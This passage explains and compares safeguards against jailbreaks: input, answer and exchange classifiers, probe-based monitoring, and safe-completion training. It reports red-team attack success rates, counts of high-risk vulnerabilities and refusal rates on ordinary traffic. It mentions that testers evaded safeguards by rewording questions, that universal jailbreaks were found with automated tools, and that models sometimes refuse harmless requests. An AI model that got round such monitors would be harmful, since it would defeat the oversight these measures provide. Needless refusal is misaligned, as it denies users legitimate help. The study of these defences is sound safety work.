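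A later, more practical version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5% in automated tests on chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and used 23.7% more computation. The human testers had not attacked this version, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak isn't evidence of its strength.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, using a sample of the testers' prompts:

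| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Adding the answer classifier removed three-quarters of the successes that remained after the input check. The starting rate was low because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid the safeguards, so even an unprotected model often failed to give the prohibited information. The testers had faced both classifiers when they wrote these prompts. People who knew they faced only the input classifier might have written different ones, so the 2% could be too low.

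### Reading the answer with its conversation

The 2026 successor uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Cunningham and colleagues made this change because some answers look harmless until a classifier can compare them with the request. They then reduced the compute required by using less demanding classifiers to decide which exchanges needed a closer check.

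One study compared four systems by counting the high-risk vulnerabilities in each. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
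| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe saves a lot of computation. It uses hidden states that the protected model has already calculated, so it adds almost none of its own.

The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the separate classifiers, testers would find an average of about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments for testers changed during the project.

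No tester found a way to get all eight answers from the final system at the required level of detail. Expert testers outside the payment programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but most of that reduction doesn't come from reading the answer in context, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The rate for people who work on related subjects can also be higher than the average over all traffic. In the 2025 tests, the rise in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and the newer study's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

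### Safe-completions

OpenAI has used a different approach, training the model itself to limit harmful detail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits. The model can answer fully, give general information without practical instructions, or refuse and suggest a safer alternative.

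The approach responds to a weakness in training models only to choose between complying and refusing. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed calculations for igniting a firework material when asked one way, but refused to give the same information when the request was worded differently. Only the apparent intent had changed, and the information would have been equally usable either way.

During the new training, separate models rate each answer's helpfulness, h, and safety, s, from 0 to 1. The reward is:

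reward = h × s

Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer with safe suggestions scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the general answer.

Under OpenAI's rules for illegal activity, the test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to causing harm. For example, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not practical guidance. The request still matters, because the model should refuse to give even general information if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

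Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether they received safe-completion training, using about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from ChatGPT traffic. The training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and kept safety at a similar level when the intent was clearly harmless or malicious. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the remaining failures were generally less severe.

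Among safe answers, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this rise comes from the scale itself, which gives a plain refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety information a higher one. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules found the new approach's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the older training.

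The reduction in severity was larger between OpenAI's released models. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's, which had safe-completion training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole reduction. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safe-completion training made answers more helpful but no safer.

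The main prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, not a jailbreak test set, so the results don't show how well safe-completions withstand a deliberate attack. This approach also has no separate monitor, so a framing that changes how the model responds to a request might also affect how much detail it includes.

### What each approach can detect

| What the system reads | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
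|---|---|---|
| The latest message | An openly harmful request or a suspicious framing | A goal that depends on earlier messages, or how much the model will reveal |
| All of the user's messages | Requests that become more concrete or add up to a harmful goal | Whether the model has supplied anything useful |
| The answer alone | Harmful detail, whatever the framing of the request | Meaning that depends on the request or earlier answers |
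| The conversation and the answer | Whether a new answer completes harmful information | Who is asking and what that person already knows |

Answer monitoring is particularly useful for concrete requests. A clearly stated task is little evidence that a request is harmful, but once the model has written the steps, a classifier can check whether they would help someone commit a crime. Answer monitoring also lets through an ambiguous question that gets a safe, general answer, which a message filter might have blocked.

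Checking the conversation as well as the answer matters when answers that are harmless individually become harmful together. Safe-completions limit the detail in each answer, but Yuan and colleagues did not test whether a series of permitted answers could together provide prohibited help. TurnGate addresses this problem directly, but it raises more false alarms on difficult harmless conversations.

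The published false-alarm rates can't show which approach is better. TurnGate's 16.6% comes from harmless conversations written to resemble attacks, while the 0.05% for Anthropic's final system comes from all kinds of traffic and a narrower set of prohibited subjects. A direct comparison would require training four versions of the same model, one each for the message, the conversation, the answer and all three together, and testing them on the same attacks and ordinary conversations.
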